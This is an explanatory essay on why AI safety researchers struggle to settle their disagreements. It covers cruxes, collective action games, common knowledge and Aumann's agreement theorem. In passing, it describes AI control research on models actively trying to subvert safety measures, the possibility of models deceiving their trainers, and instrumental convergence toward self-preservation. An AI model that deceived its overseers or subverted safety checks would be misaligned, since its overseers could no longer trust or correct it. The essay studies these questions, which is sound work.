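# Coordination Problems Inside AI Safety Communities: Why Shared Work on Disagreements Is Hard and Who Is Obliged to Do It

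## The communities, their disagreements and what a crux is

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. Its central technical problem, alignment, is how to make highly capable systems behave in ways compatible with human values, including in untested situations. People who work on this have disagreed for over a decade about how hard alignment is, which research helps and what to do in the meantime. Nearly all of them would benefit if someone found the questions behind those disagreements and settled the ones that can be answered. The coordination problem is that this work takes months, and the few who do it give up their own research during that time for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

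### The people and their channels

The rationalist community gathers around LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well. Many of today's alignment researchers came to the subject through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) 25 years ago, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Funding is dominated by effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where effort does the most good. One of their foundations, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024. The researchers work at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and at universities. Some of the commentators who write about these groups depend on the same money, including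 Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

These groups overlap heavily. Researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, houses and friends, so many of their disagreements are entrenched, having lasted years between people who know each other's arguments. Sceptics outside the field may not know those arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and the causation could run either way, since worried people read more about what worries them. Still, explaining an argument might persuade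 an engineer who has never met it, while it will do little to persuade a colleague who has heard it for ten years.

Ahmed and her colleagues have studied the field's epistemic culture, meaning the shared habits by which its members produce and pass on knowledge. According to a notice for a talk by Ahmed at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, they looked at four activities: community-building through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Members have spread through industry, academia and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching debates outside the community.

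Journals play a small part in this. Researchers put papers on preprint servers, or publish first on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where newcomers must first win the trust of existing members. One motive is speed; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. As a result, outsiders check the work less. Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks extends up to 27.8%, so the result supports only the claim that these citations are uncommon.

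Much of the argument also takes place in private documents. The LessWrong thread *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* reported that private drafts on AI safety often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, many from people who almost never wrote in public. Comments that a draft's author did not use then disappeared from view. The person who started the thread had gained access to a couple of important drafts only after hearing of them by accident and asking for an invitation. This is one participant's impression, and an old one, but Arb Research's yearly review of technical AI safety still leaves out private documents.

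### What a crux is

A crux is a claim such that changing your mind about it would change your mind about the conclusion in dispute. A double crux is a claim that is a crux for both parties. The entry LessWrong's *Double Crux* gives the case of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One believes that there are crocodiles in it, the other believes that there are none, and either would give way if persuaded on that point. The two must disagree about the claim itself, as the definition in *Training regime day 9 double crux* makes explicit; a claim that both already accept cannot be what divides them. (The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, uses the same name for a method of conversation that looks for such claims.)

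Suppose that Ana and Ben advise a fund on whether to pay for a programme in mechanistic interpretability, which is research into the computations a model performs internally. Ana favours funding it because she believes claim D, that within five years these methods will detect deception that testers who see only a model's outputs would miss. Ben opposes funding it. He thinks D is false, and he also believes claim S, that the programme's recruits would do more useful safety work elsewhere.

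S makes no difference to Ana. She wants the programme if the methods will work, and not otherwise, wherever its recruits might have gone. Ben would change his mind if he learned either that the methods will work or that the recruits would otherwise leave the field, since in the second case he would pay for the training alone. If F stands for "fund the programme", Ana holds that F is right if and only if D, and Ben holds that F is right if and only if D or not-S. D is therefore a double crux, while S is a crux for Ben only. The table shows the position each would hold if an inquiry settled one claim and their other beliefs stayed the same.

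| The inquiry finds | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| D is true | fund | fund |
| D is false | do not fund | do not fund |
| S is true | fund | do not fund |
| S is false | fund | fund |

Answering D would end the dispute whatever the answer is, while answering S would end it only if Ben turns out to be wrong. If research funding is short and the two questions are equally hard to answer, the funding should go to D.

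Real cruxes are less tidy. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris (2020) told a student audience at Stanford which beliefs his own choice of work depended on, stressing that they were not necessarily reasons for anyone else. One was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as something that can do all the smart things humans do, would be a "big deal" if it appeared in a world like the present one. He had to explain that by "big deal" he meant it would be foolish to make concrete plans for anything after AGI appeared. He added that cost mattered, since an AGI that cost $500,000 an hour to run would change little.

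Another of his cruxes was that AGI might well arrive within 50 years, and before any other change of that size. He put the chance of AGI within 50 years at about 70%. He would have given AI safety a lower priority if he had expected whole brain emulation to arrive first, and he would have rethought his life plans if he had learned that AGI was certainly more than 50 years away.

He himself found another claim "kind of sketchy", that people can do good now by working on technical problems that will matter only when AGI exists. He argued against it by analogy with a spaceship to Mars. Nobody needs to campaign today for enough food on board, because the people who build the ship will see to that. He argued in its favour that nobody yet knew how to use even an infinitely fast computer safely, which ought to be an easier problem than aligning a machine-learning system. He also proposed asking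 people how many years of safety research done when AGI is close would be worth as much to them as one year of it now. Two people who are equally afraid of AGI may give very different answers and so choose different careers.

People can also be wrong about their own cruxes. Pablo, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, uses the term "true rejection" for the actual reason someone rejects a view, and warns that people often raise a different objection. Even a complete answer to that objection may not change the critic's mind.

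### Three goals, each harder than the last

People in the field who say they want to resolve their disagreements may want any of three things. The most modest is known positions, where everybody knows what the others believe. The full form of this is common knowledge, where everybody also knows that everybody knows, and so on without end. Conjecture, an alignment company that tried to hold public discussions between researchers, called this the minimum from which any coordination must start. The field has not clearly reached it. In interviews with 17 safety experts, reported in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), the interviewers found more opposition to the standard views than they had expected.

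People share cruxes when they accept the same list of claims on which the conclusion depends, even if they still disagree about whether those claims are true. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of the Center for Applied Rationality's handbook, defines success as this kind of agreement, in which two people accept the same if-then statements. Reaching it takes more than candour, because each person has to work out what their own view rests on and then accept that the other's view rests on the same claims.

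The most demanding goal is convergence, in which the parties' beliefs move closer together. This requires evidence about the cruxes, and for some cruxes that evidence may not exist until the relevant AI systems are built. A conversation can therefore succeed in producing shared cruxes without changing either person's probabilities, and anyone who counts only changed minds will record it as a failure.

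### Coordination work and what it costs

Coordination work is time spent getting people to state, compare, record or settle their cruxes, instead of doing one's own research. The most visible burden is the time it takes, including some from people who only take part. One contributor to the Google Docs thread estimated that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long as writing it for a few colleagues. Reading the results takes time too. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in its latest yearly review, ended up with around 800 links, and conceded that the review was still too long to read.

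Writers also risk their reputations when they discuss disagreements in public. A remark that is not fully defensible invites criticism from people who have missed its point, and the writer must then either argue about a side issue or appear to dodge. Organisers need enough status to persuade others to take part. Conjecture judged that its own status in the field had been too low to get enough engagement in the discussions it began at the end of 2022, and urged somebody of higher status to try.

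Employers can also refuse to let researchers state their positions publicly. Conjecture invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and several other organisations to its discussions, and most of those it was in touch with were very interested. Many then asked their employers and told Conjecture that they could not share their positions publicly, even though it had offered to let participants edit the transcripts and veto publication. Four discussions went ahead. When Conjecture wrote its account, two were about to appear, one was waiting for approval, and OpenAI had strongly advised its employee against publishing the fourth. This is Conjecture's own account, and some of the refusals may have been partly because Conjecture was the one asking. The account is consistent with what a former OpenAI employee told Transformer about the company's review of papers and blog posts. The former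 employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that the prospect of refusal influenced which projects people took on.

### Disagreements that change what people do

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger was still working there. Both fear catastrophe, so the crux between them is more likely to be the theory that Fortune describes as the case for staying in the race. On that theory, no rival would act as responsibly, so a careful company in the lead has the best chance of working out how to build such systems safely. One person's opinions can be split in the same way. An Anthropic employee who commented on *Safety researchers should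 take public stance* thought that a global moratorium of a few decades on AI capabilities would be substantially better than the present course, but also that their own capabilities work at Anthropic was probably good on net.

A second dispute is about how far researchers can get by correcting the behaviour of present models step by step. Arb Research calls this approach iterative alignment and estimates that it occupies more than 500 full-time workers. It lists the assumptions behind the approach, including that capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that models will not easily deceive their trainers without practice. Researchers in AI control instead ask how to get useful work from systems that are actively trying to subvert safety measures. A researcher can work on control as insurance without thinking such subversion likely, but someone who does think it likely will regard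 much iterative alignment work as misdirected.

AI safety researchers also disagree about mechanistic interpretability, the subject of Ana and Ben's quarrel. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided", and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own work on it. Hendrycks attributes the surge to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers. If he is right, an exchange of technical cruxes between researchers would not address the cause of the surge. Disagreement about remedies is not limited to this method. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked experts to rate research priorities and found that opinions differed most on areas concerned with putting safety mechanisms in place, and less on evaluating risks.

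One explanation for why such disagreements last is that the work of resolving them is demanding, employers obstruct it, and hardly anyone has done enough of it to learn what it can achieve. Conjecture's project fits this explanation, since four conversations are too few to show that conversation fails. Another explanation is that the work achieves little even when people do it, because the cruxes are hard to find, nobody can yet test them, or people check them and do not change their minds. Sabien allows for that last outcome, in which a pair settles the claim they had picked and one of them discovers that the original belief has not shifted. We can distinguish these explanations by looking at cases in which people did spend many hours on a disagreement. If the problem is too little effort, long and well-run exchanges should at least produce shared cruxes, and sometimes convergence. If effort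 achieves little, such exchanges should leave the participants roughly where they began, and holding more of them would be a poor use of time.

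## Why work that helps everybody is left undone

Researchers may not hold long, well-run exchanges even if these would produce shared cruxes, because each may do better by leaving the work to somebody else. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off than it could be. Different collective action problems need different remedies. A funder can pay one person to summarize a dispute, but this will achieve little if the group needs a meeting of ten people and none of them knows that the others would come.

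### Accounts that anyone can read

A public good is something everyone can use, whether or not they helped produce it, and one person's use leaves as much for others. A clear account of a disagreement is a public good if its author posts it where everyone can read it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to produce too little of such goods even when every member wants them. A member who contributes bears the full burden of doing so but gets only a small share of the benefit, and members who contribute nothing get the same share.

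Suppose a map of the arguments about AI control takes one researcher 60 days to write and saves each of 200 people, including the writer, two days of confused argument. The group saves 400 days in total, but the writer works 60 days to save two. A researcher who counts only their own time will not write the map, whatever the other 199 people do. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept quiet.

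Many AI safety researchers chose the field for the sake of other people, so they count other people's time as well as their own. A researcher who gave everyone's time equal weight would write the map, unless there was a better use for the 60 days. But the usual alternative is alignment research, which is also a public good, so Olson's basic argument cannot explain why anyone would choose it over the map. Part of the explanation is probably what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to those who contribute. A new result helps its author get the next job or grant, and a fair account of other people's disagreements probably helps less.

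Olson also allowed for groups in which one member has enough at stake to justify paying the whole cost. Coefficient Giving may be in that position. If a map of the field's disagreements had made the foundation's $205 million of recent AI spending 1% more effective, the map would have been worth about $2 million to that foundation alone, enough to pay for several years of one person's work. A funder that declines to fund such a map may doubt that it would improve its grants by even 1%.

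Authors can also avoid the problem by limiting who can read their work. For example, people who wrote private Google Docs on AI safety got detailed criticism in return for access, which gave them a reason to write apart from any benefit to the field. But a researcher without access may spend months on an objection that somebody has already answered in one of these documents.

### Jobs that one person could do

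Some tasks are easy enough that a person would rather do them than see them left undone. Asking two well-known researchers to say publicly where they disagree might take an afternoon and some embarrassment. Only one person needs to ask, and everybody who follows the dispute would benefit. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this as the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everybody benefits if one person takes on a burden, so each hopes that somebody else will.

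Suppose each of N people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts gives up c, which is smaller than b. A person who acts gets b − c for certain, while a person who abstains gets b unless all the others abstain too. If each of the others independently abstains with probability q, abstaining is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average.

It cannot be an equilibrium for everybody to act, because each would then prefer to abstain, nor for everybody to abstain, because each would then prefer to act. If all of them follow the same strategy, they must choose at random, and they will do that only if acting and abstaining are worth the same. Setting b − c equal to b(1 − q^(N−1)) gives

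q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that all N abstain is q^N, which comes to

(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table gives results for an easy task, where the burden of doing it is 10% of the benefit to each person, and for a demanding one, where the burden is 80% of the benefit.

| People (N) | Chance that a given person acts, c/b = 0.1 | Chance that nobody acts, c/b = 0.1 | Chance that nobody acts, c/b = 0.8 |
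|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 64% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 7.7% | 78.0% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 79.8% |

Adding people makes each person less willing to act, which slightly more than cancels the benefit of having more people. The effect of group size soon levels off, because the chance that nobody acts can never rise above c/b. The size of c matters far more. In a group of 100, somebody will do the easy task nine times in ten, and on average 2.3 people will do it, so the group wastes some effort on duplicate work. Diekmann's model can therefore explain why a field would neglect demanding tasks, but not why it would neglect an easy one for a decade. If c is greater than b for everyone, nobody volunteers and the group is back in the situation Olson described.

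The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always acts and the others rely on that person. These avoid both neglect and duplication, and a manager can create one by assigning the job. A community spread over companies, non-profits and web forums has no manager, but a funder can do much the same by putting the task in somebody's job description.

In Diekmann's game, one volunteer is always enough. One person can also write a summary or send an invitation, but a conversation needs at least two. If only one person turns up, their effort benefits nobody.

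### Discussions that need everyone

A stag hunt is a game in which joint effort brings the largest reward, but only if enough players join. LessWrong's *Stag Hunt* describes a strict version, in which a player can hunt rabbit for a small guaranteed reward or hunt stag for a larger one, but gets the larger reward only if everybody else hunts stag too.

Suppose ten researchers could hold a discussion in which each states their cruxes and answers the other nine. Each researcher who joins gains 10 if all ten take part and nothing otherwise, while working alone brings a certain 3. If a researcher thinks that each of the others will join with probability p, independently, joining is worth 10 × p^9. This exceeds 3 only if p is greater than 0.3^(1/9), or about 87%. A researcher who is 80% sure of each colleague does better working alone, since the chance that all nine join is only about 13%. With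 the same payoffs, the threshold is 30% for a group of two and about 74% for a group of five. This may be one reason why researchers readily argue in pairs but seldom hold discussions as a field.

In the stag hunt, a researcher who stays away while the others take part gets 3 instead of 10. A hesitant researcher therefore already wants to join and needs only assurance that the others will. By contrast, someone who reads a public map without helping to write it benefits from other people's work, and a group might discourage that by penalizing it or rewarding contributors.

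Arnold (2019), in *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”*, applied the stag hunt to the rationalist community after wrongly expecting others to choose stag. He would see a problem that everyone could solve with a little effort, start on it, and feel frustrated and burned out some months later because too few others had joined. He used to think those others were defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, but he came to believe that many of them were making a reasonable choice. The "Schelling choice" is the option that people expect each other to pick when they have not made an agreement, and he argued that in modern Western society this is normally rabbit. Anyone who wants people to hunt stag must first get them to commit.

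He illustrated this with figures from Duncan Sabien, who also wrote the handbook chapter on double crux. Five hunters share whatever they catch. Hunting stag takes 5 units from each hunter and yields 50 in total if all five take part. Hunting rabbit takes 1 unit from each hunter and yields 3. If all hunt stag, each gains 5, and if all hunt rabbit, each gains 2. If one quietly hunts rabbit while the rest go after the stag, the group puts in 21 units and gets back only the 3 from one rabbit.

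By these figures, a hunter does 5.4 units better by joining the stag hunt than by hunting rabbit if the other four all join, and 4.6 units worse if at least one of them does not. The hunter should therefore join if the chance that all four will do so is above 46%, which means being about 82% sure of each. That threshold applies to a hunter who could recover from a failed hunt. Elliott, one of the hunters, starts with 5 units and would have 0.6 left after a failed hunt, which is too little even to hunt rabbits. Similarly, a researcher whose grant runs out in six months has more to fear from a failed joint project than a colleague with a permanent post, and may refuse to join even when the odds are good.

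Arnold recommends "Kickstarters for Stag Hunts", named after the crowdfunding website. People pledge to join a project if enough others do, and nobody has to contribute until that number is reached. He also points out that some effort is fungible. If a project needs 100 units of work, one determined person may be able to do it all, though perhaps not for long, but one person's extra work can't replace other people's adoption of a norm that everyone needs to follow. Mapping a disagreement is largely work that one person could do, while getting researchers to publish their own cruxes requires each of them to take part.

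Arnold gives an example from his own office, where the staff held regular strategy discussions on Fridays. He found one of them meandering, said so, and then opened his laptop and mostly stopped listening. A colleague later explained that he needed conversations to wander so that he could work through his doubts and reach a firm decision. Arnold thought the best meetings were the ones that had ended with documents full of ideas, but this colleague had found those mediocre. Both men were willing to put in the time, but they disagreed about what the meetings were for.

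The best objections in the comments concern the word "defect". One commenter argued that if the word has the wrong connotations, people should change it and keep the mathematics, because a game consists only of its payoffs. Another traced many quarrels to differing beliefs about what had been agreed. If you think everybody promised to hunt stag, you will see my hunting rabbit as a betrayal, even though I never expected the stag hunt to happen and was trying to catch at least something that day. A defender of Arnold's reading conceded much of this, but said that the prisoner's dilemma had led them to look for betrayal where people "just weren't coordinating around my stag". We should at least know which game a person was playing before we blame them, though whether it is wrong to stay out is a separate question.

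People can also be too quick to assume that a project is all-or-nothing. Another LessWrong commenter imagined hunters whose catch grows smoothly with their number, so that n of them bring home n^1.1 stags. Ten hunters would catch 12.6 stags and nine would catch 11.2, so losing one hunter would reduce the catch by little more than that hunter's share. The commenter was suspicious of people who claim without argument that everything depends on full participation. Many kinds of coordination work look more like this hunt. A survey of 60 researchers is useful even if 40 others ignore it, and two people can begin a discussion that a third joins later. An organiser who can divide a project into parts that are useful by themselves should do so, since each part will need fewer promises.

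### Willing people who do not know about each other

The stag hunt can fail even if everybody wants it to succeed. Suppose that all ten researchers in the earlier example would join if they were confident that the others would, but each thinks that any given colleague is only 60% likely to. Each then puts the chance that all nine others will join at about 1%, so joining seems to be worth about 0.1 and all ten work alone. They lack common knowledge of their willingness, and establishing it might cost much less than paying ten people to attend.

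David Hume argued in 1740 that people can act together only if all of them know what to expect from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits him as perhaps the first to discuss this explicitly. The idea also has some experimental support. In *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game*, Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2021) ran two preregistered studies with 4,111 participants, using a game in which a group's contributions have to reach a minimum level. Common knowledge increased cooperation, which they attribute to people being less uncertain about what the others would do. The experimenter sets the minimum in such a game, but researchers deciding whether to join a discussion about AI risk do not know how many participants it needs, so learning that others are keen may help them less.

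Eliezer Yudkowsky described how such ignorance can arise in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (LessWrong, March 2009). He had written a fundraising appeal for a non-profit and sent it to several mailing lists. People immediately posted reasons for not giving, or suggested other sources of money without offering to contact them. Donations were also arriving, some with warm messages, but no donor mentioned this on the lists, so as far as each donor could tell, nobody else had given. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the annual appeal at his childhood synagogue, where members called out their pledges from their seats and people with objections raised them at some other time.

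He blamed embarrassment about strong feelings and a culture in which clever objections signal intelligence and agreement looks like weakness. If he is right, the same culture would hamper coordination work. Somebody who proposed a joint discussion of cruxes would get a public list of the proposal's flaws, while the people who would have come said nothing. His evidence is his memory of one fundraising appeal, and he gives no count of donors or critics.

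One reply in the comments offers a simpler explanation. Donors could send a private message with their payment, and few people bother to write twice, while critics had only the mailing lists. The lists would therefore fill with objections even if donors were happy to agree in public. An organiser could correct this by publishing the donors' messages, except where a donor asked for privacy. A commenter who had worked for several non-profits added that their mailings raised more money when they mentioned the size of one donor's gift or of the average gift. These replies are encouraging because changing where messages appear is easier than changing a culture.

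Other commenters defended the habit of objecting. Some thought that comments expressing only agreement take up space without adding anything, and that people could show support by voting instead. But as one of them noted, an upvote means something closer to "you should listen to this" than "I agree", and it doesn't commit the voter to attend anything. Another warned that if there is always a fundraiser running, a rule against criticism during fundraisers leaves no time for criticism. That commenter preferred assurance contracts, which bind signers only if enough others sign. Another doubted that people's stated willingness is a good guide to what they will do, recalling that customers told McDonald's they would love to buy salads and then did not buy them. Conjecture's invitations had also drawn more interest than attendance.

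Ben Pace (2018), in *The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge*, explained why such gaps are hard to fill in a large group. Two friends on a bus can agree with a glance and a nod to get off and join an acquaintance, but a company of several thousand can make only a few sentences common knowledge among its staff, by repeating them constantly. Religious communities spend half of every Sunday hearing things they already know, and the purpose of the repetition, in Pace's view, is to let everyone present see that the others have heard them too. He concluded that our instincts suit groups of up to about 150, a size AI safety has well exceeded, and that in larger groups they lead us to mistake the difficulty of coordination for stupidity or malice.

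One reader had seen the same pattern as their employer grew from about 60 people to about 130. Informal communication broke down, and although the reader and some colleagues understood why, they could not fix it until the management changed. Another reader replied that common knowledge is useful only if it is true. A group that agrees on a mistaken view of the payoffs will coordinate on the wrong thing. In AI safety, this could happen if a few respected people announced that everyone now accepts a list of cruxes, when several researchers still disagreed but had stopped arguing.

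A more basic objection is that nobody ever has common knowledge, because a little doubt at each of the endless layers in the strict definition may leave nothing certain. *Contra Common Knowledge* takes this position, arguing in part that many LessWrong readers will miss any given post, however prominently the site displays it. A reply suggests replacing the idea with "common belief", in which people are fairly confident at each layer instead of certain. Common belief is enough for our purposes, since each participant in the ten-person discussion needed only 87% confidence in each of the others. An organiser could get participants to that level by publishing a list of people who have promised to attend, without making sure that each has read the list and knows that the others have.

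### Telling undersupply from low yield

All these explanations assume that the work would succeed if people did it. But hunters may also stay at home because they doubt that there is a stag. Let s be the probability that the ten-person discussion would achieve anything if everybody came. Joining is then worth 10 × s × p^9. If s is 0.5, each researcher has to be 94% sure that each colleague will come, and if s is below 0.3, they should all stay away even if they are certain that everybody else will come. An empty meeting room could therefore mean either that willing people failed to coordinate or that they correctly judged the meeting to be pointless.

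Paying organisers is a way to test whether coordination work is undersupplied because it demands too much of the people who do it or because it has a low yield. If the burden is the problem, an organiser with a salary and a year to spend should get results, since they can write the summary that no researcher has time for and collect conditional promises before anybody commits an afternoon. If the yield is low, the same organiser will run well-attended meetings and publish accurate transcripts, but the participants will still be unable to agree on what their disagreement depends on.

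A few such projects could be quite informative. Suppose we start by considering the two explanations equally likely, and that a well-funded and well-attended project has a 70% chance of producing shared cruxes if undersupply is the problem and a 20% chance if low yield is. One success would raise the probability of undersupply from 50% to 78%. One failure would lower it to 27%, and three failures in a row would lower it to about 5%, if the projects are independent. The 70% and 20% are guesses. Someone who thinks that even good conversations rarely work would put them closer together, and would then need more projects to learn the same amount.

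The organisers would have to say beforehand whether they aim to find shared cruxes or to reach convergence. Somebody else should compare the participants' positions before and after, because organisers whose salaries depend on results will tend to find them. An organiser who wants a success will also pick a mild disagreement between friendly people, and we would learn little about entrenched disputes from resolving it.

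Funding must also address whatever is keeping people from taking part. A salary for the organiser does not help participants who lose a week of their own research, and paying either of them will not help if a company's lawyers forbid its staff to take part. Conjecture's project ran into this legal obstacle, so it is weak evidence about how much such work yields. The many hours Nate Soares of MIRI has spent in discussion with people who disagree with him are better evidence, because those people did take part. A project's failure for lack of participants is about equally likely under either explanation, so it should barely change the odds between them.

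## Why honest and informed people may still disagree

Every invited researcher can attend a discussion and nobody may change their mind. Whether that is a failure depends on what the participants should have expected. Aumann's agreement theorem seems to imply that honest people who know each other's opinions ought to agree. If it applied to AI safety, a ten-year disagreement would mean that somebody was reasoning badly or hiding something.

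### What Aumann proved

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people with the same prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before learning anything. Each then received different information and arrived at a new probability, called a posterior, for some event. Aumann proved that if the two posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal, even if neither person knows what information the other has.

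It is not enough for each person to know the other's posterior, and Aumann gave a four-state example to show why. Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and A and B each want the probability that the state is 1 or 4. A learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and B learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The true state is 1.

A knows that the state is 1 or 2, so A gives the event a probability of 1/2. B knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so B gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number. B would give a number other than 1/3 only in state 4, which A has ruled out, and B knows that A would say 1/2 in every state. They still disagree because B's number is not common knowledge. B cannot rule out state 3, and in that state A could not rule out state 4 and would think that B might be certain of the event.

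A and B now tell each other their probabilities. A says 1/2, and B learns nothing from this. B says 1/3, which lets A rule out state 4. If A had known only that the state was 3 or 4, A would now know it was 3 and would drop to 0. Instead A repeats 1/2, so B can rule out state 3, is left with states 1 and 2, and moves to 1/2.

The proof uses the set of states that remain possible once we follow the chain of "A thinks that B may think" as far as it goes. If B's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in every state in that set, so it equals the event's probability given the set. The same is true of A's posterior, and with a shared prior there is only one such probability. Before anyone speaks in the example, the set contains all four states. B's posterior is 1/3 in three of them and 1 in the fourth, which averages to 1/2, the same as A's posterior.

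### How long agreement takes

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that two people who keep telling each other their probabilities for an event, and updating on what they hear, will eventually agree if they share a prior and each can distinguish only finitely many possibilities. For any number n, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 rounds and agree only in the last. The paper also shows that the probability they agree on can differ from the one they would have reached by pooling their information, though such cases are rare.

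A LessWrong review with the same title, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives one of these rare cases. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private. After looking at their own die, each still thinks there is a 1/6 chance that the two numbers match, so they learn nothing by exchanging probabilities. If Alice instead tells Bob that she rolled a 6, he knows whether the numbers match.

In another of the reviewer's examples, two people agree from the start but should still become more confident after hearing each other's view. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, without knowing whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin moves to about 94%, because she may have seen the other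 flip. If they had only sought a compromise between their numbers, they would have stayed at 90%. The reviewer concluded that people who imitate the procedure will often be unable to tell what to infer from a colleague's number, and should share their observations and analysis instead.

Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how much communication and computation this would require. He showed that two people with a common prior can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. To get within ten percentage points nine times out of ten, they would need 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor. The computation between messages is far more demanding. His procedure for reasoners with limited computing power takes more than 2^36,864 steps of sampling or evaluation even when ε and δ are both 1/2.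 He regarded that as a worst case that others could improve on.

Aaronson had expected these limits to explain why real people disagree. His results led him to blame the assumption of a common prior instead.

### Whether alignment researchers violate the theorem

Alignment researchers do not meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem, so the theorem does not imply that they will eventually agree. A LessWrong commenter once complained that it "demands" eventual agreement, and that the field's failure to agree was therefore concerning.

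Honest and informed people probably lack a common prior. Suppose one researcher starts 50% confident that alignment is tractable and another starts at 5%. Both then see a result that is four times as likely if alignment is tractable as if it is not. The first should move to 80% and the second to about 17%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but they are still 63 points apart.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that it is never rational for people to start from different probabilities, or priors, because people who have always had the same information have no basis for them. Aumann thought that his theorem might count against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. He added that they might instead be attributing systematic biases to each other. Aaronson considered another argument for a common prior, that nobody has grounds for favouring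 their own prior over somebody else's. He replied that you can calculate what you would believe with another person's prior without being able to adopt it.

Their probabilities are not common knowledge either. Some employers stop researchers from publishing their positions, and researchers who do publish a probability of "doom" may mean different events by it, such as human extinction and a permanent loss of control. Aumann also assumed that people report their beliefs honestly. A researcher who suspects that a colleague's optimism is partly meant for investors will not treat the colleague's number as a summary of what the colleague knows.

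A lasting disagreement may still be a sign that something is wrong. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue this in *Are Disagreements Honest?*. In the passage that Econlib reproduces, they say that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Someone who does not adjust their view at all when an equally informed colleague disagrees is treating that summary as worthless.

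*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is rational in some context. A transcript of two researchers repeating themselves therefore cannot prove that either is unreasonable. This is a weak defence of the researchers, because the context that would make their conversation rational may be nothing like the actual one.

Aaronson imagines that Alice puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 90%, while Bob puts it at 5%. If they share a prior and Alice has just told Bob her number, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. Hardly anyone expects this of a colleague. If Alice doesn't, she must think either that Bob has a different prior or that he will fail to treat her opinion as evidence, and only the second would be a fault in Bob.

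Lasting disagreement between two alignment researchers is weak evidence that one of them has made a mistake. The evidence is somewhat stronger if they have read the same papers and explained their views to each other for years, because differences in information then explain less of the disagreement. The rest comes from different priors or a mistake, and Aumann's theorem gives no way to tell which.

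### Claims about systems that do not yet exist

Differences in priors matter less as evidence accumulates. After four independent results like the one above, the researcher who began at 50% would be above 99% and the one who began at 5% would be at 93%. In AI safety, this convergence depends on whether researchers can observe the things they disagree about.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out what kinds of claims divide people on AI risk. They used a group of language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, drawing on 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. In each pair they looked for root disagreements, those that would not disappear if the speakers settled some other point. The table compares how often each kind of claim appeared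 in the arguments with how often it was the root of a disagreement.

| Kind of claim | Share of claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Disputes over definitions make up the small remainder. For AI companionship, by contrast, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements. The evidence is limited because the speakers were podcast guests rather than a sample of alignment researchers, and because language models did the classifying, although two human coders checked the extracted arguments for thirty speakers. But if the result holds for the field, two thirds of the root disagreements are about mechanisms and forecasts, which evidence could in principle settle, and few are about values.

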